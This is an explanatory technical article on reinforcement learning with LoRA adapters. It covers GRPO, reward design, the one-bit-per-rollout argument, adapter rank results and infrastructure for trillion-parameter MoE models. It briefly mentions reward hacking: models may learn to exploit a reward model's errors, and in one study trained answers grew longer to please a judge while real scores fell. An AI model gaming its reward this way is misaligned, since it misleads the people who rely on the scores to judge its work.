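RL trains the same two matrices, $A$ and $B$, as supervised fine-tuning, but it uses a score for each of the model's own answers as the training signal. A score holds far less information than an example answer, which is probably why tiny adapters have matched full fine-tuning in several RL experiments. Two studies from 2026 got worse results from LoRA, but neither tuned the learning rate for each adapter.

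### One step of GRPO

Most of these experiments used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers published in 2024, or a close relative of it. A training step begins with a batch of prompts. The current model, adapter included, writes a group of answers to each prompt, with enough randomness that the answers differ. A checker then gives each answer a reward $r_i$, and subtracting the average for the group of $G$ answers gives the advantage:

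$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

If right answers earn a reward of 1, wrong answers earn 0, and two of eight answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. The advantages are the same when one of four answers is right. Training pushes each right answer up three times as hard as it pushes each wrong one down, and the eight advantages add up to zero.

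Many versions of GRPO also divide each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is 0.43 in this example. The table shows the advantages with and without that step.

| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong | If right, after dividing | If wrong, after dividing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +0.875 | −0.125 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
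| 2 | +0.75 | −0.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| 7 | +0.125 | −0.875 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none | 0 | none |

A group whose answers are all correct or all wrong teaches the model nothing, because every advantage is zero, but it takes as much compute to generate as any other group. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance that a group of eight is wasted in this way is $p^8 + (1-p)^8$. That is 10 per cent for a problem it solves a quarter of the time, and 85 per cent for one it solves 2 per cent of the time. Groups of 32 would cut the 85 per cent to 52 per cent. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR*, trained with DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO that uses a group only if it has at least one correct and one wrong answer.

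The next step corrects for a small mismatch. The model that wrote the answers may differ slightly from the one in training, because the trainer has made an update since then or because the sampling software computes probabilities a little differently. For each token, the trainer therefore computes the ratio

$$\rho = \frac{p_{\text{learner}}}{p_{\text{sampler}}}$$

and multiplies the advantage by it. If the sampler gave a token a probability of 0.20 and the learner now gives it 0.25, the ratio is 1.25 and the token counts for a quarter more. GRPO and DAPO also clip the ratio, so that one batch can't move the model too far. With a clipping limit of 0.2, a token in a right answer stops contributing once its ratio passes 1.2, and a token in a wrong answer stops once its ratio falls below 0.8.

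Finally, the optimiser changes $A$ and $B$ to increase the sum of $\rho A_i over all the tokens. Some versions subtract a KL divergence penalty to keep the trained model close to the starting model. Computing the penalty requires the starting model's probabilities, so full fine-tuning needs a second copy of the weights. LoRA can compute those probabilities with the adapter switched off, which saves 140 GB on a 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bits. In RL runs on Llama 3.1 8B by Chen and colleagues, full fine-tuning used more than twice the GPU memory of a rank-256 adapter, although a step took about as long with either.

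### Where the reward comes from

Rewards are easiest to compute and most consistent when a program can check the answer, either by comparing the final number with the known solution or by running the model's code against tests. Designers often add other terms to this reward. Kazakov and Javat (2026), in *Structure Over Scale*, trained base models without prior supervised fine-tuning, so the models had to learn the answer format from the reward too. A right answer earned 1 point. A properly closed reasoning section followed by an answer earned up to 0.75 more, a bonus kept below 1 so that correctness always mattered more than format. Repetition, empty reasoning and invented user messages lost points. With this reward, a group of eight wrong answers can still have different scores, so the model can learn the format before it solves any problems.

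Many tasks have no single right answer, but some of them can be graded with a rubric, a list of what a good answer to a particular question should contain. Another model, the judge, rates the answer against the list. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base this way on medical and science questions, with five different judges. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, the trained models scored between 0.296 and 0.339, depending on the judge, while the untrained model scored 0.257. Changing the judge therefore made about as much difference to the score as training with one of the weaker judges.

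The judges disagreed even on explicit rubric items. One rubric required the answer to say that nobody should override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow. GPT-4o-mini gave an answer that argued the opposite 4.99 out of 5, while DeepSeek gave it 1.96. The best run combined two judges, gave more weight to the more confident one and ignored answers on which they strongly disagreed. It scored 0.364, and judging 6,400 answers cost $4.46.

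Human preferences are the third common source. People compare pairs of answers because they rarely give consistent scores to single ones, and the developer usually fits the reward model to their choices so that

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_a - r_b)}}$$

where $r_a$ and $r_b$ are the reward model's scores. Only the difference between scores matters in this formula, which suits GRPO, since GRPO subtracts the group average anyway. A reward model can score any kind of answer, but it has errors of its own, and a model trained against it may learn to exploit them.

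Model judges aren't always more reliable when they compare answers than when they rate them. Liu, Harrington and colleagues also had judges pick the better of two answers. On a 1,000-question subset of HealthBench, models trained on these comparisons scored about as well as models trained on ratings when the judge was GPT-4o-mini (0.312 against 0.296) or DeepSeek (0.306 against 0.317). With Gemini as the judge, the model trained on comparisons scored 0.172, below the untrained model's 0.266 on the same subset.

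### About one bit per rollout

Every token of the example answer provides a training signal in supervised fine-tuning, whereas GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward gives a rollout of several thousand tokens a single score. Thinking Machines Lab argues that the model can learn at most about one bit from such a rollout.

The argument starts from the gradient for one rollout, which is the advantage times $\nabla \log p(\text{rollout})$, the direction that would make this rollout more likely. Computing that direction does not require knowing whether the answer is right, so all the update's information about the reward comes from the advantage. An advantage that can take only two values carries at most one bit, and less when the outcome is predictable. Each result carries 0.81 bits on average if the model is right a quarter of the time, and 0.14 bits if it is right 2 per cent of the time.

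In its main experiment on MATH, a set of competition problems, the company trained on about 10,000 problems with 32 answers to each, or 320,000 rollouts, which provide at most 320,000 bits of information. A rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million parameters, nearly ten times the number of bits, and each parameter can store around 2 bits. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a well-known reasoning model trained by RL, learned from 5.3 million rollouts, and the company predicts that a low-rank adapter could reproduce that training too. In *RL Learning with LoRA*, an account of adding LoRA to the training library prime-rl, the practitioner kalomaze also treats the density of the learning signal as LoRA's main limit.

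This argument applies only to methods that use one score per rollout. Other kinds of RL can extract much more from each rollout. In *SRPO*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) had a model write notes on its own attempt, then used the same model, with the notes in its prompt, to score every token of a new attempt. If the 320,000 rollouts in the MATH run had 2,000 tokens each, this method would produce 640 million scores, and a rank-1 adapter might be too small.

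The bound also covers only what the model learns about the reward. Each update contains a lot of noise from the particular words of each answer, and this noise moves the weights too until it mostly averages out over many samples. An adapter with enough capacity for the information may still not learn it, since training can fail for other reasons.

### Full fine-tuning against rank 1

Thinking Machines Lab tested its prediction on Llama 3.1 8B, using MATH and GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. It chose Llama over Qwen because Qwen's pretraining included data that improves maths, which makes it harder to tell what RL adds. It tried a range of learning rates for every LoRA rank and for full fine-tuning, then compared the best results. Rank-1 adapters reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning, within the noise of RL. LoRA also did well over a wider range of learning rates than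 full fine-tuning, and its best rate was again about ten times as high.

As in supervised training, adapters on the attention matrices alone did worse than adapters on the feed-forward matrices. Reinforcement learning provides one bit of information per rollout, and an attention-only adapter has plenty of capacity for that, so the result supports the company's view that placement affects how an adapter learns as well as how much it can store.

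A larger experiment trained Qwen3-8B-Base on DeepMath, a bigger and harder set of maths problems, with answers of up to 8,192 tokens. Different LoRA ranks and full fine-tuning produced almost identical learning curves and almost identical results on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American school mathematics competition. Both methods also produced longer reasoning, in which the models checked and corrected their work.

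Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning*, trained rank-16 adapters on eight Llama and Qwen models of 1 billion to 7 billion parameters and measured how evenly each adapter spread its changes over the 16 available directions. The changes spread out over time under supervised training at moderate learning rates, but became concentrated in fewer directions under GRPO at every learning rate tested. This pattern fits the results above and suggests that RL leaves much of even a modest rank unused.

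### Learning maths with 13 parameters

Ordinary LoRA can't go below rank 1, which still means millions of parameters. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, devised a smaller adapter called TinyLoRA. It first breaks each weight matrix into its singular value decomposition, a sum of simple patterns ordered by strength, and keeps the two strongest. The update can only remix those patterns:

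$$W' = W + U\Sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{u} v_i P_i\Big)V^{\top}$$

Here $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ hold the two patterns and their strengths, and the $P_i$ are small, fixed random matrices. Training adjusts only the $u$ numbers $v_1, \dots, v_u$. Different layers can share the same numbers, so the whole adapter can shrink to a single parameter.

Training 13 parameters (26 bytes) with GRPO raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's GSM8K score from a reported 76 per cent to 91 per cent. Training 120 parameters raised it to 95 per cent. Supervised fine-tuning on reference solutions reached 83 per cent with 13 parameters and 84 per cent with 120. Morris and colleagues attribute the difference to what the model must store under each method. A reference solution mixes useful steps with incidental wording, and supervised fine-tuning has no signal to separate them. In RL, the reward correlates with the useful features,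 while the incidental ones average out over repeated samples.

The one-bit estimate is also a loose upper bound for the adapter with 13 numbers. Training used 7,500 problems, with four answers to each and three passes through the data, which makes 90,000 rollouts. At one bit per rollout, the model could have learned at most 90,000 bits. The finished adapter holds 208 bits, about a four-hundredth of that maximum.

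### What the base model contributes

The 15-point gain on GSM8K is less reliable than it looks. In a second set of results in the same paper, where training used harder problems, the untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scores 88.2 per cent on GSM8K, 12 points higher than in the first set. Training 13 parameters raises this to 91.8, a gain of under four points, and full fine-tuning raises it to 91.7. The gap between the two scores for the same untrained model suggests that prompting and answer format affect the result a great deal, and a tiny adapter could easily learn a format.

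Format can't easily explain all of the improvement. On six maths tests, including GSM8K and AIME, the same model averaged 40.3 before training, 50.1 after training 13 parameters, 53.2 after training 196 and 55.2 after full fine-tuning. Training 13 parameters gave about two thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and needed only a change of style, such as writing longer solutions. That is plausible, but they don't test it directly.

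Other models needed larger adapters. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths model with a lower starting average of 37.2, got only 29 per cent of the full gain from 196 adapter parameters, against 87 per cent for the instruction-tuned model. Llama needed roughly ten times as many adapter parameters as Qwen for the same performance, and barely improved with fewer than five. With about 100 adapter parameters, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 74 per cent on GSM8K, and the Llama model of the same size averaged 60 per cent. Morris and colleagues note that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. If so, part of RL's effect may have been to help Qwen recall them.

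Kazakov and Javat found an even larger difference between base models. They trained on DeepMath-Hard, the 5,399 hardest problems in DeepMath. Qwen3 8B reached 79 per cent with its best LoRA adapter, while Llama 3.1 8B reached 2.7 per cent and Apertus 8B, an independently developed model, reached 2.3 per cent. Other kinds of adapter barely helped the two weaker models, which probably solved so few problems that nearly every group of answers was all wrong. The result on 13 parameters is therefore better evidence of how close Qwen already was to solving school maths than of how small an adapter can be in general.

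Morris and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer trained parameters to get within 5 per cent of full fine-tuning. They suggest that trillion-parameter models might need only a handful of trained parameters for many tasks, but the models they trained were much smaller and all their tasks were maths.

### A collapse above rank 64

Kazakov and Javat trained Qwen3 8B on DeepMath-Hard with ranks from 1 to 256, using GRPO and groups of eight. Accuracy was 79.3 per cent at rank 1, 77.3 at rank 32 and 73.1 at rank 64. At rank 128 it fell to 4.7 per cent, and at rank 256 to 2.3. Larger batches made things worse:

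| Rank | 64 answers per step (674 steps) | 128 answers (337 steps) | 256 answers (168 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 78.1% | 64.0% | 20.3% |
| 64 | 73.1% | 8.7% | 6.0% |
| 128 | 4.7% | 4.1% | 3.3% |
| 256 | 2.3% | 3.2% | 3.5% |

Every run made one pass through the problems, so larger batches also meant fewer updates. This explains why rank 8 did badly with 256 answers per step, since it was still improving when training ended, but not why rank 64 never began to learn in that setting. A second random seed gave nearly the same results at rank 64. Increasing the group size from 4 to 16 raised the score at rank 256 only from 2.3 to 6.6 per cent.

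The sweep still suggests that small adapters can work well. Rank 1 tied for the highest accuracy, and rank 8 did as well as full fine-tuning, at 78.1 per cent against 77.3. Differences of a few points mean little, because full fine-tuning scored between 64 and 78 per cent over three seeds. On Enigmata, a set of logic puzzles, full fine-tuning scored 19.1 per cent and rank 8 scored 11.8, but that test used only one seed.

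Neither a lack of capacity nor the number of directions the adapters used can explain why rank 128 failed when rank 1 worked. By the measure Liu, Wang and colleagues used, the failed rank-256 adapter spread its changes over about 18 directions, while the working rank-64 adapter used about 14. DoRA, a variant of LoRA that learns the length and direction of each column of weights separately, lost accuracy gradually and still scored 75 per cent at rank 64, the highest rank tried. Kazakov and Javat conclude that an adapter's structure matters more than its size.

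### The rubric run in which LoRA trailed

Liu, Harrington and colleagues compared full fine-tuning with rank-32 LoRA on Qwen3-4B-Base over 100 steps. They scored both on the 1,000-question subset of HealthBench, with answers cut off at about 4,000 characters.

| Reward during training | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 0.296 | 0.295 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 as judge | 0.317 | 0.295 |
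| Gemini and DeepSeek, ignoring strong disagreements | 0.330 | 0.295 |

LoRA scored the same with all three rewards, while full fine-tuning scored higher with the better ones. Liu, Harrington and colleagues take this as a sign that the adapter was too small to benefit from a better reward.

The tie in the first row may come from the length limit. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, 43 per cent of the fully fine-tuned model's answers reached the limit, against 1.4 per cent of the LoRA model's. Full fine-tuning's score rose to 0.314 when the team penalised long answers during training. With the same judge and no penalty, it scored 0.339 on the whole English test, which allowed much longer answers. LoRA may therefore have trailed full fine-tuning with all three rewards.

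The largest gap, 3.5 points, may partly be luck. The 0.330 was the best score from several runs that differed only in how much disagreement they allowed between the judges, and the team chose that run on the same 1,000 questions. The runs with the next stricter and next looser limits scored 0.301 and 0.273, so the three scores span 5.7 points.

### Learning rate or richer rewards?

The ratings probably held too little information to expose a small adapter's limits, though they held more than right-or-wrong scores would. Each run had 6,400 rollouts. The average of two whole-number ratings from 1 to 10 can take 19 values, which is at most 4.2 bits, so a run supplied at most about 27,000 bits. A rank-32 adapter on this model has roughly 66 million parameters. Richer rewards also can't explain the collapse of Qwen3 8B, because every rank had the same reward.

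The learning rate is a much better explanation for the rubric result. LoRA and full fine-tuning both used a rate of 0.000005, but by Thinking Machines Lab's multipliers, LoRA needs a rate ten to fifteen times higher. The rubric runs used a larger scaling factor, $\alpha/r = 2$ instead of 1, which lowers the multiplier to between 7 and 11 by Chen and colleagues' formula. If 0.000005 suited full fine-tuning, it was several times too low for LoRA. LoRA's reward rose more slowly during training, and all three rewards led to the same score, as one would expect if none of the runs had learned much. A LoRA run at 0.00005 would test this, and it should be short because the team's best configuration took eight GPU-hours.

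A poor learning rate can easily lower LoRA's score by three points. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) used supervised learning to train a classifier to recognise unsafe prompts. LoRA scored 3.4 points lower at the learning rate chosen in advance than at its best rate, while full fine-tuning scored only 0.2 points lower. The best rate for LoRA was again ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning.

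RL is more sensitive to the learning rate than supervised training is. In supervised runs by Chen and colleagues, a rate that was too low only slowed learning. In their RL runs on Llama 3.1 8B, a rate that was too low or too high substantially reduced the final reward, and training could take two to four times as long.

RL may also need lower learning rates than supervised training does. Liu, Wang and colleagues traced this to subtracting the group average. When they trained on the model's own correct answers, training behaved like GRPO only if they subtracted the average. In a simplified mathematical model, progress per step grows with the learning rate $\eta$ and the damage from noise grows with $\eta^2$, so the net gain is roughly $a\eta - b\eta^2$, which peaks at $\eta = a/2b$. Subtracting the average cancels much of what the answers in a group have in common, which reduces $a$ relative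 to $b$ and lowers the best rate.

The collapse above rank 64 is harder to explain. Kazakov and Javat used a learning rate of 0.00001 for every rank, and they accept that tuning it for each rank could move the point of collapse. But they also used the usual $\alpha/r$ scaling, which should make one rate work for all ranks. Chen and colleagues confirmed this in RL, where the best rate was nearly the same at every rank. Early learning curves should also be almost identical across ranks, yet with 256 answers per step, rank 8 learned and rank 64 didn't. Untuned rates may have contributed, but current theory doesn't predict such a sharp break.

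Kazakov and Javat report that Thinking Machines Lab saw no collapse at rank 128 on the same base model. The two setups differed in batch size, training length and learning rate schedule. A software fault that affects only high ranks would also produce this pattern. Repeating ranks 64 to 256 at several learning rates, in different software, would resolve much of the uncertainty. Until then, there is little reason to use a high rank for RL with one score per rollout. A rank between 8 and 32 avoids the collapse and, on present evidence, does not reduce accuracy.

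### Signs of a failing run

The average reward is the first metric to watch. In the high-rank runs with 256 answers per step, it stayed near zero throughout. Possible causes include a learning rate that is too low and prompts that are too hard. The share of groups with both right and wrong answers helps distinguish these two causes. If almost no groups contain both, the model needs easier problems or larger groups.

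The reward can also rise and then crash. When Kazakov and Javat trained Qwen3 8B at a constant learning rate, using an adapter type called QuanTA, the reward peaked near step 200 and was close to zero by step 280. Gradually lowering the rate over the run prevented this. Thinking Machines Lab didn't have this problem with constant rates, so lowering the rate isn't always necessary, but it is a simple precaution with small batches.

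KL divergence can reveal instability that the reward doesn't explain. Trainers estimate it by averaging $\log(p_{\text{new}}/p_{\text{old}})$ over tokens that the new model has written. They can compare successive versions of the model to see whether individual updates are too large, or compare the current model with the starting one to see how far the run has drifted. Zhang and colleagues trained a 28-layer model of roughly 1.5 billion parameters with PiSSA and MiLoRA, the two LoRA variants that start from opposite parts of the weight matrix. Both produced higher KL divergence and larger gradients than plain LoRA, and their rewards collapsed. The team attributes this to the variants' starting values, which enlarge the updates. Adapters that started with $B$ at zero and a more evenly scaled $A$ trained stably. The KL value at which training becomes unstable varies between models, so the most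 useful comparison is with an earlier stable run on the same setup.

Answer length is harder to interpret. In maths, longer answers often mean that the model has learned to check its work, but when a judge scores the answers, they may only mean that the judge gives long answers higher scores. When gpt-oss-120b was the judge in the rubric study, the share of answers reaching the 4,000-character limit rose from 4 per cent before training to 97 per cent after it, and the score on the length-limited test fell from 0.266 to 0.208. Growing length is a warning sign if scores on separate test questions don't rise too. In that study, LoRA kept answers much shorter than full fine-tuning did, but if its learning rate was too low, it may just have changed the model less.

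Entropy measures how varied the model's choices are. For one token it is $-\sum p \log p$ over all possible next tokens, and is zero when the model is certain. It normally falls during RL, because training favours answers that already work. Liu, Shi and colleagues describe entropy collapse as a common problem in which the model explores less and less without getting better at reasoning. Scoring answers relative to their group makes this worse, because eight nearly identical answers tend to be all right or all wrong, which leaves no advantages to learn from. If entropy is close to zero and the reward has stopped rising, more steps on the same prompts are unlikely to help.

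## Training models of several hundred billion to a trillion parameters

Most of the controlled comparisons of LoRA with full fine-tuning used models of 32 billion parameters or fewer. A trillion-parameter model is trained in the same steps but takes up dozens or hundreds of GPUs, and its routers make the probabilities behind each RL update less reliable. Several teams have used RL to train adapters on models of one to three trillion parameters. Their reports are good evidence that the training systems work, but much weaker evidence of how much the models learned.

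### A memory budget for Kimi K2

RL usually needs two copies of the model, one in the training engine and one in the sampling engine, which generates the rollouts. The table applies the earlier rule of 16 bytes per trained parameter to Kimi K2's 1.04 trillion parameters. The last column assumes 4-bit experts and 16 bits for everything else.

| | Full fine-tuning | LoRA on 16-bit weights | LoRA on 4-bit experts |
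|---|---|---|---|
| Training engine | 16.6 TB | 2.1 TB | 0.6 TB |
| Sampling engine | 2.1 TB | 2.1 TB | 0.6 TB |
| Total before adapters and activations | 18.7 TB | 4.2 TB | 1.2 TB |
| 80 GB GPUs to hold the total | 234 | 52 | 15 |

These totals agree well with what engineers report. Jiang (2026), in *Optimizing Reinforcement Learning at Trillion-Parameter Scale*, puts the minimum for full-parameter RL on Kimi K2 Thinking at 288 A100 GPUs with 80 GB each, 256 for training and 32 for sampling. This is for texts of about 4,000 tokens, with everything kept in GPU memory. In December 2025, Mind Lab, a company Jiang is affiliated with, ran LoRA RL on K2 using 64 H800s, also with 80 GB each. If Mind Lab kept two 16-bit copies of the model, the budget above would fill 81 per cent of the GPU memory in both cases.

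The LoRA run therefore used 22 per cent as many GPUs as the smallest cluster that can do full-parameter training. Cheng, in *Mind Lab puts continual learning to the test with Macaron-V1*, gives a figure of about 10 per cent, which implies a comparison with some 640 GPUs rather than with that minimum. A full-parameter run with long answers could easily need that many.

Storing the frozen experts at 4 bits shrinks the job to a single machine. Fireworks, which sells training as a service, lists eight B300 GPUs for LoRA training on Kimi K2.5 and 64 B200s for its other K2.5 configuration. Eight B300s have 2.3 TB of memory in total, so K2.5's 16-bit weights would leave almost no room for anything else. Orbit, an open-source framework from SphereLab, runs both training and sampling for Kimi K2.6 on eight B200s with 1.4 TB of memory in total, according to xyzlabs' *Orbit Claims Single-Node RL Post-Training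 for Trillion-Parameter AI Models*. SphereLab reported that rewards and test accuracy rose over about 200 steps. It also trained the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek V4-Pro on the same kind of machine. Memory use was stable, but scores barely moved because the model already did well on the training problems.

Full fine-tuning can use less GPU memory too. *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3* (Feng and Bertoncini, 2026) describes how the company Applied Compute fine-tunes all 2.8 trillion parameters of Kimi K3. Only the 16-bit working weights stay on the GPUs. The precise copy of the weights and Adam's two averages are kept in the host computers' ordinary memory, with each average stored at 16 bits. Because the parameters are updated in chunks, host memory doesn't need to hold a complete set of gradients. That leaves 10 bytes per parameter, or 28 TB for K3, which is also the size of one saved checkpoint.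 Saving a checkpoint would take 75 to 90 minutes at the 5 to 6 GB per second that the team measured on shared storage. Bypassing the operating system's file cache made saving 2.2 to 4.4 times faster.

### Splitting the model across GPUs

Training software can divide the work among GPUs in four ways, and large runs combine several of them. Pipeline parallelism gives each group of GPUs a different set of consecutive layers. Tensor parallelism splits individual matrices across GPUs, which combine their partial results after each multiplication. Expert parallelism puts different experts on different GPUs. Context parallelism divides the tokens of a very long text among GPUs.

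Jiang's layout for full-parameter training leaves little GPU memory to spare. The 256 training GPUs form two pipeline stages of 128, and the second stage has 31 of K2's 61 layers. Expert parallelism spreads each layer's 384 experts over the 128 GPUs, three to a GPU. Each GPU in that stage therefore holds 93 experts of 44 million parameters, or 4.1 billion parameters. At 16 bytes per parameter, they take up 66 GB of the GPU's 80 GB, leaving 14 GB for its share of the attention blocks and the activations. With LoRA, the same 93 experts would need 8 GB at 16 bits per parameter, so each GPU can hold many more experts.

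Splitting the experts across GPUs slows training. At every MoE layer, each token's data has to travel to the GPUs that hold its eight experts, and the results have to travel back. The GPUs also wait for one another when the router sends more tokens to some experts than to others. Using fewer machines for a LoRA run reduces both this traffic and the hardware cost.

### Adapters for 384 experts

On a dense model, the adapter is too small to matter much for memory. On an MoE model it can be enormous if every expert gets its own. Each K2 expert has three matrices of 7,168 by 2,048, so its adapter has 3 × (7,168 + 2,048) = 27,648 parameters for each unit of rank. At rank 32, the experts in K2's 60 MoE layers need

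$$60 \times 384 \times 27{,}648 \times 32 \approx 20.4 \text{ billion}$$

adapter parameters. One adapter per layer, shared by all 384 experts, needs only 53 million. Between these extremes, the experts can share one of the two LoRA matrices and keep the other separate, or have separate adapters of lower rank. Thinking Machines Lab took the low-rank option in its Qwen3-30B-A3B experiment and divided the rank by the number of active experts, which would turn rank 32 into rank 4 on K2.

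| Expert adapters on Kimi K2 | Parameters | File at 16 bits | Memory in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, rank 32 | 20.4 billion | 41 GB | 326 GB |
| Half-shared, rank 32 | 4.6 billion | 9 GB | 73 GB |
| Separate, rank 4 | 2.5 billion | 5 GB | 41 GB |
| Fully shared, rank 32 | 53 million | 0.1 GB | 0.8 GB |

The half-shared row assumes that the experts share the matrix on the wider, 7,168-number side. Attention adapters add little to any of the rows.

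Jiang describes one adapter shared by all the experts in each layer but gives the size of K2's rank-32 update as "32B". The update would not have 32 billion parameters even if each of the 384 experts in a layer had its own adapter. The figure may have been confused with K2's active parameter count, which is 32.6 billion.

LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* describes a half-shared adapter on a larger model. K3 has 896 experts in each of 92 layers. Each expert takes a compressed version of the token's data, a list of 3,584 numbers, and converts it to 3,072 intermediate values. The experts share the LoRA matrices on the 3,584 side and have their own on the 3,072 side. At rank 32, the adapter has about 24 billion parameters, compared with 53 billion if each expert had a fully separate adapter. The saving is proportionally smaller than on K2 because the two sides of a K3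 expert are nearly the same size.

A separate adapter learns only from the tokens routed to its expert, which in K2 is about 2 per cent of them on average. A shared adapter learns from every token but has to apply the same correction to every expert in the layer. By the one-bit-per-rollout estimate, 53 million parameters are more than enough for most RL runs, so capacity alone is no reason to avoid sharing. It is not yet known whether a shared adapter can teach a trillion-parameter model as much as separate adapters can.

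### Why the two engines disagree

The sampling engine, often vLLM or SGLang, runs code optimised for generating text quickly, while the training engine, often NVIDIA's Megatron, runs different code optimised for computing gradients. Computers round after each calculation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The two engines therefore give slightly different probabilities for the same token, even with identical weights. Storing the sampler's weights at lower precision can widen the difference.

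A small rounding difference usually stays small in a dense model, but a router can turn it into a large one because it selects only some of the experts for each token. In Jiang's example, the sampling engine scores expert 7 at 0.501 and expert 9 at 0.499, so it picks expert 7. The training engine scores them at 0.498 and 0.502 for the same token, so it picks expert 9. This change of 0.003 in each score sends the token through different weights, which changes the inputs to later layers. K2 selects eight experts in each of 60 layers, or 480 per token.

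This affects RL more than supervised fine-tuning, because RL uses the probabilities to weight each token. If the trainer routes an answer through different experts from those that produced it, the update adjusts the wrong experts. The error can also build up. The Ling Team (2025) proved in *Every Step Evolves* that, under certain conditions, the KL divergence between the engines grows by at least a constant factor with every step. Growth of 1 per cent a step would make it about seven times as large after 200 steps.

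### Correcting, discarding and replaying

The mildest remedy is importance correction, which weights each token by the ratio $\rho$ from the GRPO step described earlier. It works well when the engines nearly agree, but a few tokens can dominate the batch when they don't. For example, if the sampler gave a token a probability of 0.01 and the trainer gives it 0.20, that token gets a weight of 20. Mind Lab used a truncated version on K2, which caps the weight.

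Rejection drops the tokens or whole answers on which the engines disagree most. The Ling Team's method, IcePop, compares the two engines' probabilities under the same weights, which separates their disagreement from the change that training has made to the model. It divides the trainer's probability for each token by the sampler's and ignores the token if the ratio falls outside a set range, which was 0.5 to 5 in the team's trillion-parameter run. A token with a probability of 0.20 in the sampler and 0.09 in the trainer has a ratio of 0.45 and is dropped. If the trainer's probability were 0.25, the token would stay and get a weight of 1.25. Every dropped token is lost training data, and neither correction nor rejection makes the engines route tokens to the same experts.

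In router replay, the sampling engine records which experts each token used, and the training engine sends the token through those same experts when it computes the update. The record contains only the experts' ID numbers. K2 needs 480 of these per token, so at two bytes each, the record for a million tokens takes up just under 1 GB.

Layer and expert numbers are easy to get wrong. Jiang describes two bugs that sent tokens to the wrong experts during training. In one, vLLM numbered all the model's layers, while Megatron numbered only those with routers. In the other, vLLM had copied its busiest experts to balance the load and recorded the numbers of the copies rather than the originals.

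*MinT* (2026), Mind Lab's paper on its MinT training system, gives rough figures for how often routes differ. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, about 97 scoring attempts per million fell outside the recorded route in a run without replay, compared with about 13 per million in a run with it. On the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the rate was 253 per million even with replay. The two 30-billion-parameter runs differed in length and weren't a controlled comparison, so they are weak evidence that replay improves what a model learns.

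Replay also covers only expert choices. Z.ai's GLM-5 models have a second selection step, in which a component called an indexer chooses which earlier tokens each new token may attend to. MinT can't replay those choices, so it fixes the causes of mismatch it can find and, like IcePop, discards badly mismatched tokens.

It is less clear how much 4-bit sampling contributes to the divergence between trainer and sampler. LMSYS measured a minimum KL divergence of about 0.002 between a 16-bit trainer and a 4-bit sampler on K3, and attributed it to the 4-bit weights. Feng and Bertoncini found about the same divergence on K3 whether the sampler used 4 or 16 bits, which suggests that other differences between the engines caused much of it. They think K3 tolerates 4-bit sampling well because only 47 per cent of its active parameters are in low precision, against about 97 per cent for GLM-5.2. Orbit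 removes the difference in precision by using the same low-precision base for training and sampling.

### Merging the adapter or sending it alone

After each update, the sampler needs the new version of the model. The trainer can merge the adapter into the base weights and send the full result, which for K2 is 2.1 TB at 16 bits. The sampler then needs no special support for LoRA. The trainer can instead send only the adapter, but the sampler must then compute the extra term $B(Ax)$ for every token, which slows sampling.

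Sending the adapter alone also avoids a rounding problem. If the sampler stores its weights at 4 bits, rounding erases any merged update that moves a weight less than halfway to the next of its sixteen possible values. In the K3 run, the sampling engines kept their 4-bit base weights unchanged and added the adapter's output at 16 bits.

*MinT* timed both routes on smaller Qwen3 models:

| | 4B, adapter | 4B, merged | 30B, adapter | 30B, merged |
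|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of file | 0.26 GB | 8.1 GB | 1.7 GB | 61 GB |
| Preparing or loading | 0.04 s | 72 s | 46 s | 402 s |
| Tokens per second once running | 15.6 | 20.6 | 5.7 | 6.9 |

On the 30-billion-parameter model, the adapter route saved 356 seconds at the start of each step, but the merged model generated text 21 per cent faster. If that speed difference also held in large batches, merging would be quicker once a step's answers took more than about 28 minutes to generate. *Macaron-V1* (2026), a later Mind Lab report, cautions that the measured ratios apply to particular handoff paths, not to training speed in general.

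Either route can fail without an error message. Feng and Bertoncini found that the sampling engine had multiplied two sets of K3's parameters together when it first loaded the model and kept using the old product after later updates, which corrupted the rollouts. LMSYS guards against this by having the trainer and the sampler score the same fixed answer at every step. If only the trainer's score changes, the sampler isn't using the new adapter. LMSYS's software also checks that every $B$ matrix starts at zero and reports an error if an update changes nothing.

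### Ring-1T

Ring-1T, which the Ling Team at Inclusion AI released in October 2025, is the best-documented case of full-parameter RL at this size. It has a trillion parameters, of which about 50 billion are active. The team first fine-tuned a base model on long worked solutions, mostly in maths, science and code. It then ran RL on problems with checkable answers, and then a second round of RL on human preferences, covering instruction following, creative writing and safety.

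Each step of the first RL stage used 480 problems with eight answers to each, and an answer could run to 65,536 tokens, so a step could involve up to 252 million tokens. A few very long answers could leave most of the GPUs idle, so the team ended each round of sampling once the finished answers reached a set number of tokens. The updated model then continued the unfinished answers in the next step. One answer can therefore contain text from several versions of the model, which is another reason to compare probabilities carefully.

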